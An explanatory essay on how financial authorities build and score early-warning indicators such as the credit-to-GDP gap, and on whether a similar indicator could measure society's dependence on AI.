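# Early-warning indicators for systemic crises and their use for dependence on AI

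## What an early-warning indicator does, and what dependence on AI means

An early-warning indicator is a statistic that an authority watches because high values have tended to come before crises. Financial authorities use them most. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far private borrowing, as a share of GDP, has risen above its long-run trend. Indicators could also be used outside banking, for any weakness that grows slowly and does damage only when something else goes wrong. Dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) may be such a weakness. As firms, hospitals and public offices hand work to AI systems, some of them lose the means to do it any other way.

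### The authorities that watch the whole system

Bank supervisors traditionally check banks one at a time, making sure each holds enough cash and enough capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything). The European Central Bank (ECB) calls this work microprudential in *A quick guide to macroprudential policies* (2017). Macroprudential policy concerns the whole financial system or large parts of it, and a macroprudential authority is the public body responsible for that policy.

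Early-warning indicators help guard against systemic risk. The International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board (a forum of financial regulators) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank for central banks) define this in *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016) as the risk that damage to some or all of the financial system will widely disrupt financial services and harm the rest of the economy.

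Inspecting every bank separately does not remove this risk, because a step that is sensible for one bank can hurt the others. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012) described how this happened in 2008, when he chaired the US Federal Reserve. Firms that had lost their short-term funding sold assets to raise cash. The sales pushed down prices, which weakened every other firm that held similar assets. As borrowers weakened, lenders demanded more collateral or withdrew, which forced further sales. Before the crisis, according to Bernanke, no public body in the United States or most other advanced economies had both the mandate and the power to act against such collective risks.

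Many countries have since created one. In Britain it is the Financial Policy Committee, chaired by the governor of the Bank of England; in Ireland and New Zealand the central bank itself decides; in the United States the finance ministry chairs a committee of regulators. These bodies can typically collect information from other authorities and tighten or loosen the rules on banks, for instance by making them hold extra capital while risk is building up. Extra capital costs banks and borrowers something now, while the benefit is a milder crisis later, which might never have happened anyway, and IMF-FSB-BIS warn of a bias toward doing nothing or acting too late. One attraction of an indicator with a threshold is that it gives the committee a reason to act that was set in advance.

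IMF-FSB-BIS also divides systemic risk into weaknesses that build up over time, as debt does, and weaknesses in the structure of the system at a given moment, as when many banks rely on the same intermediary. Both dimensions matter for AI.

### Vulnerabilities, triggers and signals

The crisis of 2007–09 began with losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit. Bernanke put the potential losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but he pointed out that the world's stock markets sometimes lose more than that on paper in one day, with no obvious harm. The collapse of dot-com shares a few years earlier had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, and only a short and fairly mild recession followed.

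So the size of the first loss does not explain the size of the crisis, which Bernanke attributes to where the losses fell. Many kinds of investor shared the dot-com losses, but the mortgage losses fell heavily on a few firms at the centre of the financial system. These firms had borrowed a great deal and relied on short-term loans that lenders could quickly refuse to renew. The subprime losses were the trigger, the shock that set off the crisis. The heavy borrowing and unstable funding were vulnerabilities, existing weaknesses that made the shock much worse.

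This diagnosis was made after the fact, and it is fair to doubt whether anyone could have made it beforehand. Bernanke (2013) answered that doubt with the same distinction between vulnerabilities and triggers. Vulnerabilities exist in the system before the shock arrives, so they can be measured in advance. A trigger is a particular event, and there are many candidates. But measuring a vulnerability requires somebody to collect the data, and as he said in his earlier speech, lightly regulated lenders did not have to report the data that would have shown how exposed they were.

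Financial early-warning indicators are meant to measure vulnerability to a crisis, not the event that triggers it. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (BIS, 2018), for example, uses the share of income that households spend on interest and loan repayments. The indicator is the difference between this share and its average over the previous 20 years. The threshold for a red alert is 1.4 percentage points above the average. The signal is on when a country crosses this threshold and off otherwise. BIS counted a crisis as predicted if the signal had been on at least once in the 12 quarters before the crisis started, a period called the forecast horizon.

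The horizon is long because an authority needs time to act and banks need time to adjust. It is also long because, according to the BIS, these indicators can pick up a build-up of weakness but cannot be expected to pinpoint when a crisis will come. The credit-to-GDP gap often starts signalling five to seven years ahead, which the scoring rules count as a false alarm even if the crisis arrives. As a rule of thumb from the same sample, a crisis follows a signal only about half the time. The BIS therefore treats a signal as a reason to look more closely at a country, and a signal from an AI indicator would hardly deserve more weight than that.

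### Using AI and depending on it

AI adoption is how many people or firms use AI, and how much they use it. AI dependence is how much would be lost, and for how long, if AI were withdrawn, failed or gave wrong results. Adoption can be a misleading measure of dependence, although it is far easier to count.

Two insurers, Alder and Birch, each receive 1,000 claims a day. At both firms an AI system settles 800 of them and staff settle the rest. Alder has kept its old rule-based software running, rehearses the switch back to it twice a year, and could settle 600 of the 800 claims on time without AI. Birch has scrapped the old software and let most of its claims staff go, and could settle 100 of the 800 on time. The AI provider goes down for five working days. Once service returns, each firm can settle 200 claims a day from its backlog on top of the new ones.

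| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that AI settles | 80% | 80% |
| Share of that work the firm can still do on time without AI | 75% | 12.5% |
| Claims unsettled after five days | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Working days needed to clear them | 5 | 17.5 |

The two firms would score the same on a survey of AI adoption. They differ almost entirely in their fallback capacity, shown in the second row of the table. The example understates Birch's disadvantage in one respect, because an outage is easy to notice. If the system instead kept running but began to underpay a certain type of claim, Alder's staff might spot the discrepancy because they still occasionally settle such claims by the old method, while Birch would probably learn of it from its customers.

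*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how financial firms should prepare for AI failures, sorts cases like these into three types. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could move to another model or provider with acceptable effort and time, degradable if it could fall back on a manual process or simpler software without intolerable harm to the service, and irreducible if there is no workable fallback. Alder's dependency is degradable, at least in part, and Birch's is close to irreducible. The paper also uses a separate measure, criticality, which is how much the AI component contributes to an important service. Both measures are needed because a missing fallback would hardly matter if, for example, Birch's AI wrote only the staff newsletter.

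Survey data show the same difference between adoption and dependence, though less clearly. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published a survey of 196 firms. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. These figures measure adoption. Other answers give evidence of dependence, since many firms rated their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. Adoption can also be wide while dependence is limited, as with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). About 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, and in most cases the agent recommended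 and a person decided.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024. The rise from 75% to 86% may therefore partly reflect who answered. The report also notes that most of the detailed findings come from only 105 full responses, and that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The finding on exit plans has been measured only once, so it doesn't show a trend yet.

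Adding up firms' answers would not measure society's dependence on AI. Suppose ten insurers each plan to hire temporary claims staff from the same agency if their AI fails. Each plan is sound on its own, but if all ten firms use the same AI provider and lose it on the same morning, the agency has staff for perhaps two of them. The fire sale of 2008 was the same kind of problem, which is why AI needs a macroprudential view as well as a firm-by-firm one. The survey gives some reason to think such a shared failure is plausible. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models for 54%.

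Dependence also limits what people in charge can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but still find it very hard because it has no workable alternative. The paper links this to gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of people's ability to take back what they have delegated. It does not treat this loss as inevitable, and its remedies, which resemble Alder's habits, are independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work, and rehearsed transitions.

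### The AI investment boom is a different risk

Central banks also warn, often alongside the first warning, that technology companies are spending enormous sums on data centres and borrowing more and more of the money. The Bank of England puts the AI-related financial exposure of the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, 2026) reported that the hyperscalers were on course to issue over $305 billion of debt in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular roughly means that AI companies fund one another's purchases, which makes it hard to tell how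 much real demand there is.

These warnings describe a possible financial crisis of a fairly familiar type. The vulnerability is debt and concentrated shareholdings, and the trigger would be a loss of faith in AI profits. According to the Cyprus Mail, the Bank of England described this sequence in July 2026, in which investors reassess AI's prospects, share prices fall, and borrowing and crowded positions amplify the fall. The ECB added in November that debt funding could spread losses from share markets to bond markets, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

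None of that requires anyone to depend on AI. Share prices could halve even if every firm were as well prepared as Alder. Investors would lose a great deal, but claims would still be settled. A faulty software update could also stop thousands of firms like Birch on a day when markets were calm. Central banks treat the two risks separately. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside suppliers as an operational risk, apart from valuations and debt, and the Bank of England discusses common technologies and providers under cyber and operational risk. Milliken and Seers report that the Bank drew its lesson about common providers from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services.

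The two risks can still combine. If an AI provider ran out of money and closed, the bust would be the trigger and customers' dependence on the provider would be the vulnerability. An indicator of dependence should measure only the vulnerability, so it should exclude AI share prices and data-centre debt.

### No past crises to score against

To the extent that authorities trust financial indicators, they do so because economists can check them against history, though that history is short. The best-covered series in the BIS study, the credit-to-GDP gap, spans 42 economies, often from 1980 onward, and includes only 30 crises. When BIS compared all its indicators on the same data, it had 19 crises, 12 of which were part of the global crisis of 2007–09. BIS asks readers to treat the results with caution, and no single country has had enough crises to justify its own threshold.

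AI services have gone down and come back, but no AI failure on record has done damage on the scale of a banking crisis. An authority can still define and measure society's dependence on AI, but without past crises it cannot show that a warning line at 60% is better than one at 40%. The usual score, the noise-to-signal ratio, divides the rate of false alarms by the rate of correctly predicted crises, and the second rate can't be calculated when there have been no crises.

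Anyone who still wants to build the indicator has to start with how economists construct and score measures such as the credit-to-GDP gap, and how they test them using only the data available at the time and on crises they had set aside. The next steps are to choose an AI event to warn of and then the data series that might signal it in advance. Outages, bans, withdrawn services, simulations, the record of older technologies and forecasters' judgement can partly make up for the lack of AI crises to test against. Setting the threshold and deciding what an authority should do when the indicator crosses it have to wait for the results of those tests.

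## Building a financial indicator: the credit-to-GDP gap and its companions

The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio of household and company debt to GDP, minus that ratio's estimated long-run trend. The standard version comes from the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The committee, in which bank supervisors from many countries agree on common capital rules, wanted a number that every country could compute in the same way. Authorities would use it to help decide how much extra capital banks should hold during a boom.

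### Which debt to count

Credit was one of several candidate indicators. Bank profits gave good warning in the United States and Britain before the crisis of 2007–09 and in Spain in the early 1990s, but poor warning elsewhere. Bank losses failed as an indicator because they are low in any good year, whether the expansion is healthy or reckless. The ratio of credit to GDP, by contrast, tended to rise smoothly and well above its trend before the most serious crises.

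The Basel Committee defines credit as all loans and debt securities owed by households and non-financial firms, whether the lender is a local bank, a foreign bank or a bond fund. It excludes government debt, which tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones and so would obscure the cycle in private credit. It also excludes lending between financial firms, although it accepts that such lending can spread losses.

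Banks may supply as little as 30% of the credit that American households and firms receive, though data on bank lending alone would be easier to collect. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (Drehmann, 2013) compares gaps computed from bank credit and from total credit. In Britain, the bank credit gap showed no large build-up before 2007, because other investors funded much of the boom by buying securities backed by loans, while the total credit gap had been climbing since the early 2000s. Across 33 crises in 39 economies, a gap of more than 10 percentage points preceded 70% of crises when Drehmann used total credit and 48% when he used bank credit.

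The Basel Committee had two further reasons for defining credit broadly. Banks can suffer from a credit boom even when other lenders drive it, and a rule that counted only bank loans would encourage banks to move lending elsewhere.

The advantage of total credit over bank credit may not hold everywhere. Detken, Fahr and Lang (2018), in *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term*, found that bank credit gave the better warning in the euro area, Denmark, Sweden and Britain. They looked only at crises with domestic causes, while Drehmann's sample covered more of the world and included some crises that came from abroad. The best series seems to depend on which crises the indicator is meant to predict.

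### The ratio and its trend

Dividing credit by GDP makes countries of different sizes comparable. It also produces a smoother series than the growth rate of credit, which fluctuates from quarter to quarter. However, the ratio can rise because GDP has fallen. Between the last quarter of 2008 and the second quarter of 2009, the British ratio rose from 164.5% to 170.7%. Credit grew by 1.6% and GDP shrank by 2.1%, so the fall in GDP accounts for more than half of the rise.

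The ratio also tends to climb for decades as a country's financial system develops. More families get mortgages and more firms can issue bonds, which need not lead to trouble. Some countries would eventually stay above a fixed warning threshold of, say, 150% of GDP, while others would never reach it. Subtracting the trend removes this benign growth, which economists call financial deepening, and compares each country with its own past.

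The Basel Committee estimates the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool for separating slow movements in a series from faster ones. Write y for the credit-to-GDP ratio and g for its trend. With data for quarters 1 to T, the filter chooses the trend values that make the following sum as small as possible, as Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine (2021), in *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises*, set out:

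```
Σ (y_t − g_t)²   +   λ × Σ [ (g_{t+1} − g_t) − (g_t − g_{t−1}) ]²
t = 1 … T                t = 2 … T−1
```

The first part grows as the trend moves away from the data. The second grows when the trend bends, meaning that its slope changes from one quarter to the next. The smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets how heavily bends count relative to distance from the data. If λ were zero, the trend would copy the data and the gap would always be zero, while a very large λ would make the trend almost a straight line.

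The Basel Committee sets the smoothing parameter λ to 400,000. Suppose the trend has been rising by half a point a quarter and the data start rising by 1.5 points a quarter. If the trend matched the new pace at once, the change in its slope would add 400,000 to the sum that the filter minimizes, as much as if the trend stayed 100 points away from the data for 40 quarters. Spreading the same change evenly over 40 quarters would add only 10,000. The trend therefore turns very slowly, and a sudden surge in borrowing shows up almost entirely in the gap.

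For ordinary business cycles, economists usually set the smoothing parameter λ at 1,600 when the data are quarterly. In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis justify using 400,000 for the credit gap because credit cycles last about four times as long. The usual scaling rule multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio, which gives 4⁴ × 1,600 = 409,600, or roughly 400,000. They add that this value also gave the best forecasts of crises, so the choice is supported partly by evidence from past crises.

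The trend must also be one-sided, so an economist calculating it for the end of 1988 uses data only up to then, even if she is working in 2008. For the next quarter, she adds one observation, runs the filter again and keeps only the newest trend value. Authorities in 1988 could not have known how borrowing would change in 1989, so including later data would make the indicator look better at predicting crises than it was. Some economists dispute the filter itself, partly because its estimate for the latest quarter can change a good deal as new data arrive.

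### From the gap to a capital buffer

The last step turns the gap into a suggested countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that banks build up in a boom and can use in bad times. The buffer is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a bank's riskier loans count for more than its safer ones. With the gap in percentage points, the Basel mapping is:

```
gap of 2 or less:         buffer = 0
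gap between 2 and 10:     buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8
gap of 10 or more:        buffer = 2.5%
```

Suppose a country's GDP over the past year was 2,000 billion and its households and firms owe 3,520 billion, giving a credit-to-GDP ratio of 176%. If the one-sided trend is 170%, the gap is 6 percentage points, halfway between the two thresholds, and the suggested buffer is 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with 400 billion of these assets would need 5 billion of extra capital.

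The Basel Committee chose the thresholds by looking at past crises. It wanted the lower one to come on two to three years before a crisis, because banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, and to stay off in normal times. It wanted the buffer to reach its maximum before crises as severe as Japan's in the 1990s. The buffer did not exist before 2007, but the committee's British figures show what the mapping would have suggested:

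| Quarter | Ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 Q1 | 102.8 | 110.1 | −7.3 | 0 |
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q4 | 131.9 | 127.0 | 4.9 | 0.91% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |

The committee dates the start of the British crisis to the third quarter of 2007, so the first signal would have come three years before it. Banks would have been given a year's notice of the full buffer in the third quarter of 2006, so they would have had to meet it only as the crisis began.

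The table also shows a drawback of removing the trend. From 1999 to the crisis, the ratio rose by 47.5 points and the trend by 26.2, so the trend absorbed more than half of the increase. A long boom can raise the trend so much that the gap shrinks even while debt is still growing quickly. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis give the example of the Netherlands, where the gap signalled from 1998 to 2004 and the banking crisis came in 2008, partly because of losses abroad. Filtering the ratio alone cannot distinguish healthy financial deepening from a slow boom, which is one reason the Basel Committee treats the suggested buffer as a starting point for judgement.

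The thresholds are set in percentage points of GDP and are the same for every country. A 2-point gap is about 5% of total credit where the ratio is 40%, but little more than 1% where it is 170%. Credit can therefore grow by a much larger percentage in a country with little debt before the buffer applies. The committee accepted this because it found no link between the gap and a country's stage of development, and because common thresholds seemed to work about equally well across countries.

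### Debt payments and house prices

The credit gap measures how much people owe but not what the debt costs them. The debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on loan payments, measures that cost. The BIS used it as its household indicator and also computes it for households and firms together. Borrowers who owe exactly one year's income and repay a twentieth of it each year spend 8% of their income on the debt at an interest rate of 3%, and 11% at 6%. The higher rate does not change how much they owe, so the credit gap does not move, but they have less left over if they lose work.

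Most countries do not collect figures on repayments. The BIS estimates them from the amount of debt, its maturity and the interest rate, so the debt service ratio rests on more assumptions than the credit gap. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that the credit gap was the better indicator between five and two years before a crisis, and the debt service ratio was better in the last two years.

The property price gap applies the credit gap's method to housing, measuring how far inflation-adjusted house prices deviate from a slow one-sided trend. Housing matters because it serves as collateral. When prices rise, a family can borrow more against the same house, and the extra borrowing helps the next buyer bid more. But house prices usually slow down or start to fall before a crisis, and the BIS found that the gap carried no useful information in the final year before one. An official who sees prices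 level off cannot reliably tell whether it is a welcome correction or the end of a boom.

### Combining the series

Credit and house prices reinforce each other in a boom, so a signal from both should be more convincing than a signal from either. The BIS's combined signal comes on when a debt indicator crosses its threshold and the property price gap has been above 11 at some point in the previous 12 quarters. The two don't have to be high at the same time.

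The hypothetical boom below shows why the second condition is backward-looking. The debt threshold is 9 points, and the crisis begins in year 6.

| Year | Credit gap | Property price gap | Both high now | BIS rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 14 | off | off |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | off | off |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | on | on |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | off | on |
| 5 | 13 | −2 | off | on |

The simultaneous rule gives one year of warning and then switches off, just as households are most indebted. An authority might well take that as good news and become less cautious. The BIS rule stays on because it still counts a recent housing boom after prices have turned. Counting recent booms also lets the BIS set a lower threshold for debt, since the boom already supports the signal. The BIS rule produced fewer false alarms for each crisis it caught.

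A composite indicator can also be a weighted average. Lang, Izzo and colleagues (2019), in *Anticipating the bust*, present one from the ECB, the domestic cyclical systemic risk indicator. Detken and colleagues had described its construction the year before. It has six parts:

| Series | Form | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bank credit as a share of GDP | two-year change | 36% |
| Current account balance as a share of GDP | level | 20% |
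| House prices relative to income | three-year change | 17% |
| Share prices after inflation | three-year growth | 17% |
| Debt service ratio | two-year change | 5% |
| Total credit after inflation | two-year growth | 5% |

The current account balance is roughly what a country earns from the rest of the world minus what it spends there, so a country with a large deficit is borrowing from abroad. The table contains no Hodrick-Prescott trend because Detken and colleagues found that changes over two or three years warned of European crises better than gaps did, and because some euro-area credit series are only 10 to 15 years long, which makes a slow trend unreliable.

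Percentages of GDP and growth rates of share prices are not in the same units, so the ECB economists first put the six series on one scale. From each value they subtract the median for all countries and dates, and they divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values usually spread. They then take the weighted average:

```
indicator = Σ weight_j × (value_j − median_j) / standard deviation_j
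```

If all six series were one standard deviation above their medians, the indicator would be +1. If bank credit were two standard deviations above its median, share-price growth one below, and the other four at their medians, it would be 0.72 − 0.17 = 0.55.

Lang and colleagues derived the weights from past crises. They created a variable equal to 1 from 12 to 5 quarters before a crisis and 0 otherwise, then used a regression to find the combination of the six series that best matched it. They report that this combination gives better warning of crises in euro-area countries than the credit-to-GDP gap does.

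The two kinds of composite have different weaknesses. The BIS rule treats a country just short of the debt threshold the same as one with hardly any debt growth. The ECB average moves gradually, and because it is a simple sum, an official can see how much each series contributed. But weak share prices can cancel out strong credit growth, and a series with a small weight can have almost no effect on its own. A debt service ratio three standard deviations above its median would add only 0.15 to the average.

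Neither composite would have detected trouble that came from abroad. German banks ran into difficulty in 2007 largely because of losses on investments in the United States and Ireland. The year before, Germany's credit ratio was about 11 points below its trend. Detken and colleagues therefore built a second index for each country, which averages the readings of all foreign countries, weighted by its banks' exposure to each. Germany's second index rose considerably between 2003 and 2008.

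### What the method needs

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis endorse a rule of thumb that the credit gap should not be used with less than ten years of data, and they want at least twenty to judge how well it forecasts. If a series begins near the peak of a boom, the trend starts too high and stays too high for years, which hides the next boom. They tested the effect of the starting point by computing each country's gap twice, once from the full series and once without its first five years. The two versions could take twenty years to agree completely, though the suggested buffers usually matched after ten.

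The data must also be measured consistently over time. In 1998 a change in how Japan compiled its credit statistics moved the ratio by about 10 points at once. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis simulated a jump of that size and found that it distorted the gap for more than 20 years unless someone corrected the earlier data. By these standards, the British figures on AI use in finance are far too few, covering only 2022, 2024 and 2026, and changes to the survey after 2024 make them hard to compare.

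The choice of series also needs a theory. With only a few dozen crises on record, a patient search would turn up many series that happened to rise before most of them. Economists chose credit and property prices because they had a theory of how booms end, drawn largely from Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger. In good times lenders and borrowers grow confident, credit pushes up the price of houses and shares, and the higher prices seem to justify more credit. Eventually borrowers owe so much that a modest fall in prices or incomes leaves many of them unable to pay. Critics point out that no formal model defines how much credit is too much, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis concede this. But the theory does explain why the trend should be slow, why the warning can come years early, and why a housing boom still matters after prices have stopped rising.

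An indicator of AI dependence would need an account of the same kind. One candidate is how Birch, the insurer, ended up without a fallback. As long as the AI system works, old software and spare staff look like waste, so each year without a failure gives a firm another reason to cut them, and those cuts make the next failure more expensive.

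## Scoring an indicator against past crises

Economists score an early-warning indicator by computing it for many countries over several decades, noting each quarter in which it would have signalled a crisis, and checking whether one followed. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart made the method popular with their 1999 study of banking and currency crises, and BIS economists still use a version of it.

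### Sorting the quarters

The economist first fixes a threshold and a forecast horizon. Every quarter in the sample then falls into one of four groups, here with the letters that Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, gave them:

| | Crisis within the horizon | No crisis within the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Signal on | A (correct signal) | B (false alarm) |
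| Signal off | C (missed) | D (rightly off) |

The scores are simple ratios of these counts:

```
hit rate               =  A / (A + C)
false-alarm rate       =  B / (B + D)
noise-to-signal ratio  =  false-alarm rate / hit rate
```

Suppose the sample covers 12 countries for 30 years, or 1,440 quarters, and contains 20 crises. With a horizon of 12 quarters, 240 quarters are pre-crisis quarters and the other 1,200 are normal ones. An invented indicator gives these results:

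| | Pre-crisis quarters | Normal quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal on | 144 | 144 | 288 |
| Signal off | 96 | 1,056 | 1,152 |
| All | 240 | 1,200 | 1,440 |

The hit rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 12%, and the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.2. A signal that came on at random would be on equally often in quarters that precede a crisis and quarters that don't, so its ratio would be about 1.

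An indicator's score depends on which quarters and crises economists include. BIS economists leave out the period after a crisis breaks out, when a country is neither in normal times nor approaching a crisis. They also leave out crises that came from abroad, and they take the dates of the rest from published lists, which involve some judgement about what counts as a crisis.

The BIS also counts hits by crisis instead of by quarter, so one signal within the horizon is enough for a hit. If the invented indicator was on at some point before 16 of the 20 crises, its hit rate by this method is 80% and its noise-to-signal ratio falls to 15%, although the indicator has not changed. False alarms still count by quarter, so the ratio divides a share of quarters by a share of crises.

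### Moving the threshold

Each threshold produces its own pair of rates. A lower one catches more crises and raises more false alarms. Drehmann published results for the total credit gap at five thresholds, based on 33 crises. Multiplying his hit rates by his noise-to-signal ratios gives the false-alarm rates:

| Threshold (percentage points) | Crises caught | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
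|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 44% | 48% |
| 4 | 85% | 35% | 41% |
| 6 | 82% | 27% | 33% |
| 8 | 79% | 21% | 26% |
| 10 | 70% | 15% | 22% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 10 makes the indicator miss seven more of the 33 crises but removes about two thirds of the false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed crisis is compared with a false alarm.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an indicator's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the signal is never on, to the top right, where the threshold is so low that the signal is always on. The curve of a useless indicator follows the diagonal between these corners, while that of a good one bulges towards the top left, where hits are frequent and false alarms rare.

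The area under this curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. When both rates count quarters, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter has a higher reading than a randomly chosen normal quarter.

The evidence behind a single country's curve can be coarse. *Evaluating EWIs* (2018), a short BIS guide to scoring early-warning indicators, tests the British credit gap against the crises of 1991 and 2007. With two crises, the hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A threshold of 9 points catches both crises, with some false alarms. Lowering it only adds false alarms. Raising it removes some, but at 11.5 it misses the 2007 crisis and the hit rate drops to 50%.

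An economist who had only the British data would therefore choose a threshold of about 11.5, and a slightly higher one would miss half the crises. This happens with larger samples too. Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, explain that any "optimal" threshold will be at such a tipping point, because the search raises the threshold to reduce false alarms and stops just before it would miss too many crises. They advise authorities to consider a broad range of thresholds.

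The AUC does not require choosing a threshold, but it averages over many that no authority would use, such as one that keeps the signal on in nine quarters out of ten. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* defines a partial AUC, which measures the area only over the part of the curve that matches realistic preferences.

### Weighing missed crises against false alarms

Alessi and Detken put an authority's preferences into a loss function, a formula for how bad its errors are:

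```
L           =  θ × C/(A + C)  +  (1 − θ) × B/(B + D)
usefulness  =  min(θ, 1 − θ) − L
```

The first fraction is the share of pre-crisis quarters without a signal, and the second is the false-alarm rate. The weight θ (theta), between 0 and 1, reflects how much the authority cares about avoiding missed crises relative to false alarms. At 0.5, a one-percentage-point increase in either rate matters equally to the authority.

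The usefulness formula compares the indicator with having none. An authority without an indicator can never act, which misses every crisis and costs θ, or it can always act, which makes every normal quarter a false alarm and costs 1 − θ. It would choose the cheaper of these. The indicator helps only if its loss is lower still. For the invented indicator, which misses 40% of pre-crisis quarters and has a false-alarm rate of 12%, the results are:

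| Weight on missed crises (θ) | Loss with the indicator | Loss without it | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.1 | −0.048 |
| 0.3 | 0.204 | 0.3 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 | 0.344 | 0.2 | −0.144 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is 20% in every row, yet an authority that puts a weight of 0.1 on missed crises should ignore the indicator. An authority with a weight of 0.8 would do better to keep its rules tight all the time than to wait for this signal, though it might find a lower threshold useful. Alessi and Detken therefore reject the older test, which accepted any indicator with a ratio below 1.

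Alessi and Detken think most central bankers put a weight below 0.5 on missed crises, meaning they mind false alarms more. A central bank can soften a bust by cutting interest rates and lending freely, but the public will blame it if it ends a boom over a false alarm. Even when it acts correctly, nobody sees the crisis it prevented. Alessi and Detken allow that the crisis then under way may have raised the weight. In the same year, Borio and Drehmann thought authorities might worry more about missed crises than about false alarms.

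The weight could in principle come from costs. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, model an authority that can impose capital buffers before a possible crisis. The buffers cost something whether or not the crisis comes, and they remove part of the damage if it does. Their condition for the best threshold amounts to a simple rule:

```
act when   probability of a crisis × damage avoided  >  cost of acting
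```

If buffers cost 1% of GDP, a crisis costs 20%, and buffers prevent 30% of that damage, they save 6% of GDP in a crisis, so acting pays once the probability of a crisis exceeds one in six. If the signal carries no information, the authority should act always or never, and acting always amounts to a permanent capital requirement. But nobody knows these costs well. Drehmann and Juselius cite simulations in which realistic costs were consistent with caring almost entirely about missed crises or almost entirely about false alarms. They prefer the AUC because it does not require a weight for each type of error.

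But an authority that wants a threshold has to weigh the errors somehow. Borio and Drehmann compared several ways of doing it, using annual data for 18 industrial countries from 1980 to 2003 with 13 crises. One of their signals came on when the credit gap was high together with either the property price gap or the share price gap. How they chose the thresholds made a large difference:

| Rule for choosing thresholds | Crises caught | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
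|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on both errors | 92% | 11% | 12% |
| Lowest noise-to-signal ratio | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest ratio that still catches two thirds of crises | 69% | 4% | 6% |

Minimising the noise-to-signal ratio alone selected thresholds so high that the signal gave no false alarms but caught only one crisis in 13. This happens because the ratio falls whenever false alarms shrink faster than hits, even if hardly any hits remain. The rule in the third row, which became the usual one at the BIS, minimises the ratio while catching at least two thirds of crises.

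Of the five thresholds Drehmann tested for bank credit, 10 points gave the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, 21%, but caught only 48% of crises. A threshold of 6 points had a ratio of 26% and caught 73%, so 6 is the choice under the BIS rule, which requires an indicator to catch at least two thirds of crises. That minimum is a compromise with no deeper justification, and Borio and Drehmann used three quarters for their main results.

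### The BIS results of 2018

The BIS study of 2018, by Iñaki Aldasoro, Claudio Borio and Mathias Drehmann, applied the two-thirds rule to its 42 jurisdictions. It tested familiar series such as the credit gap alongside two newer kinds, household debt and borrowing from abroad. Here cross-border claims are lending from abroad to a country's banks and other borrowers, and the indicator is the three-year growth rate of these claims relative to GDP. Each indicator has its longest available sample in this table:

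| Indicator | Threshold | Crises in sample | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio | Ratio when combined with house prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household debt service ratio | 1.4 | 19 | 68% | 18.7% | 12.1% |
| Total debt service ratio | 1.8 | 28 | 68% | 22.4% | 11.8% |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 9 | 30 | 80% | 25.7% | 20.9% |
| Cross-border claims | 34 | 29 | 72% | 27.3% | 19.0% |

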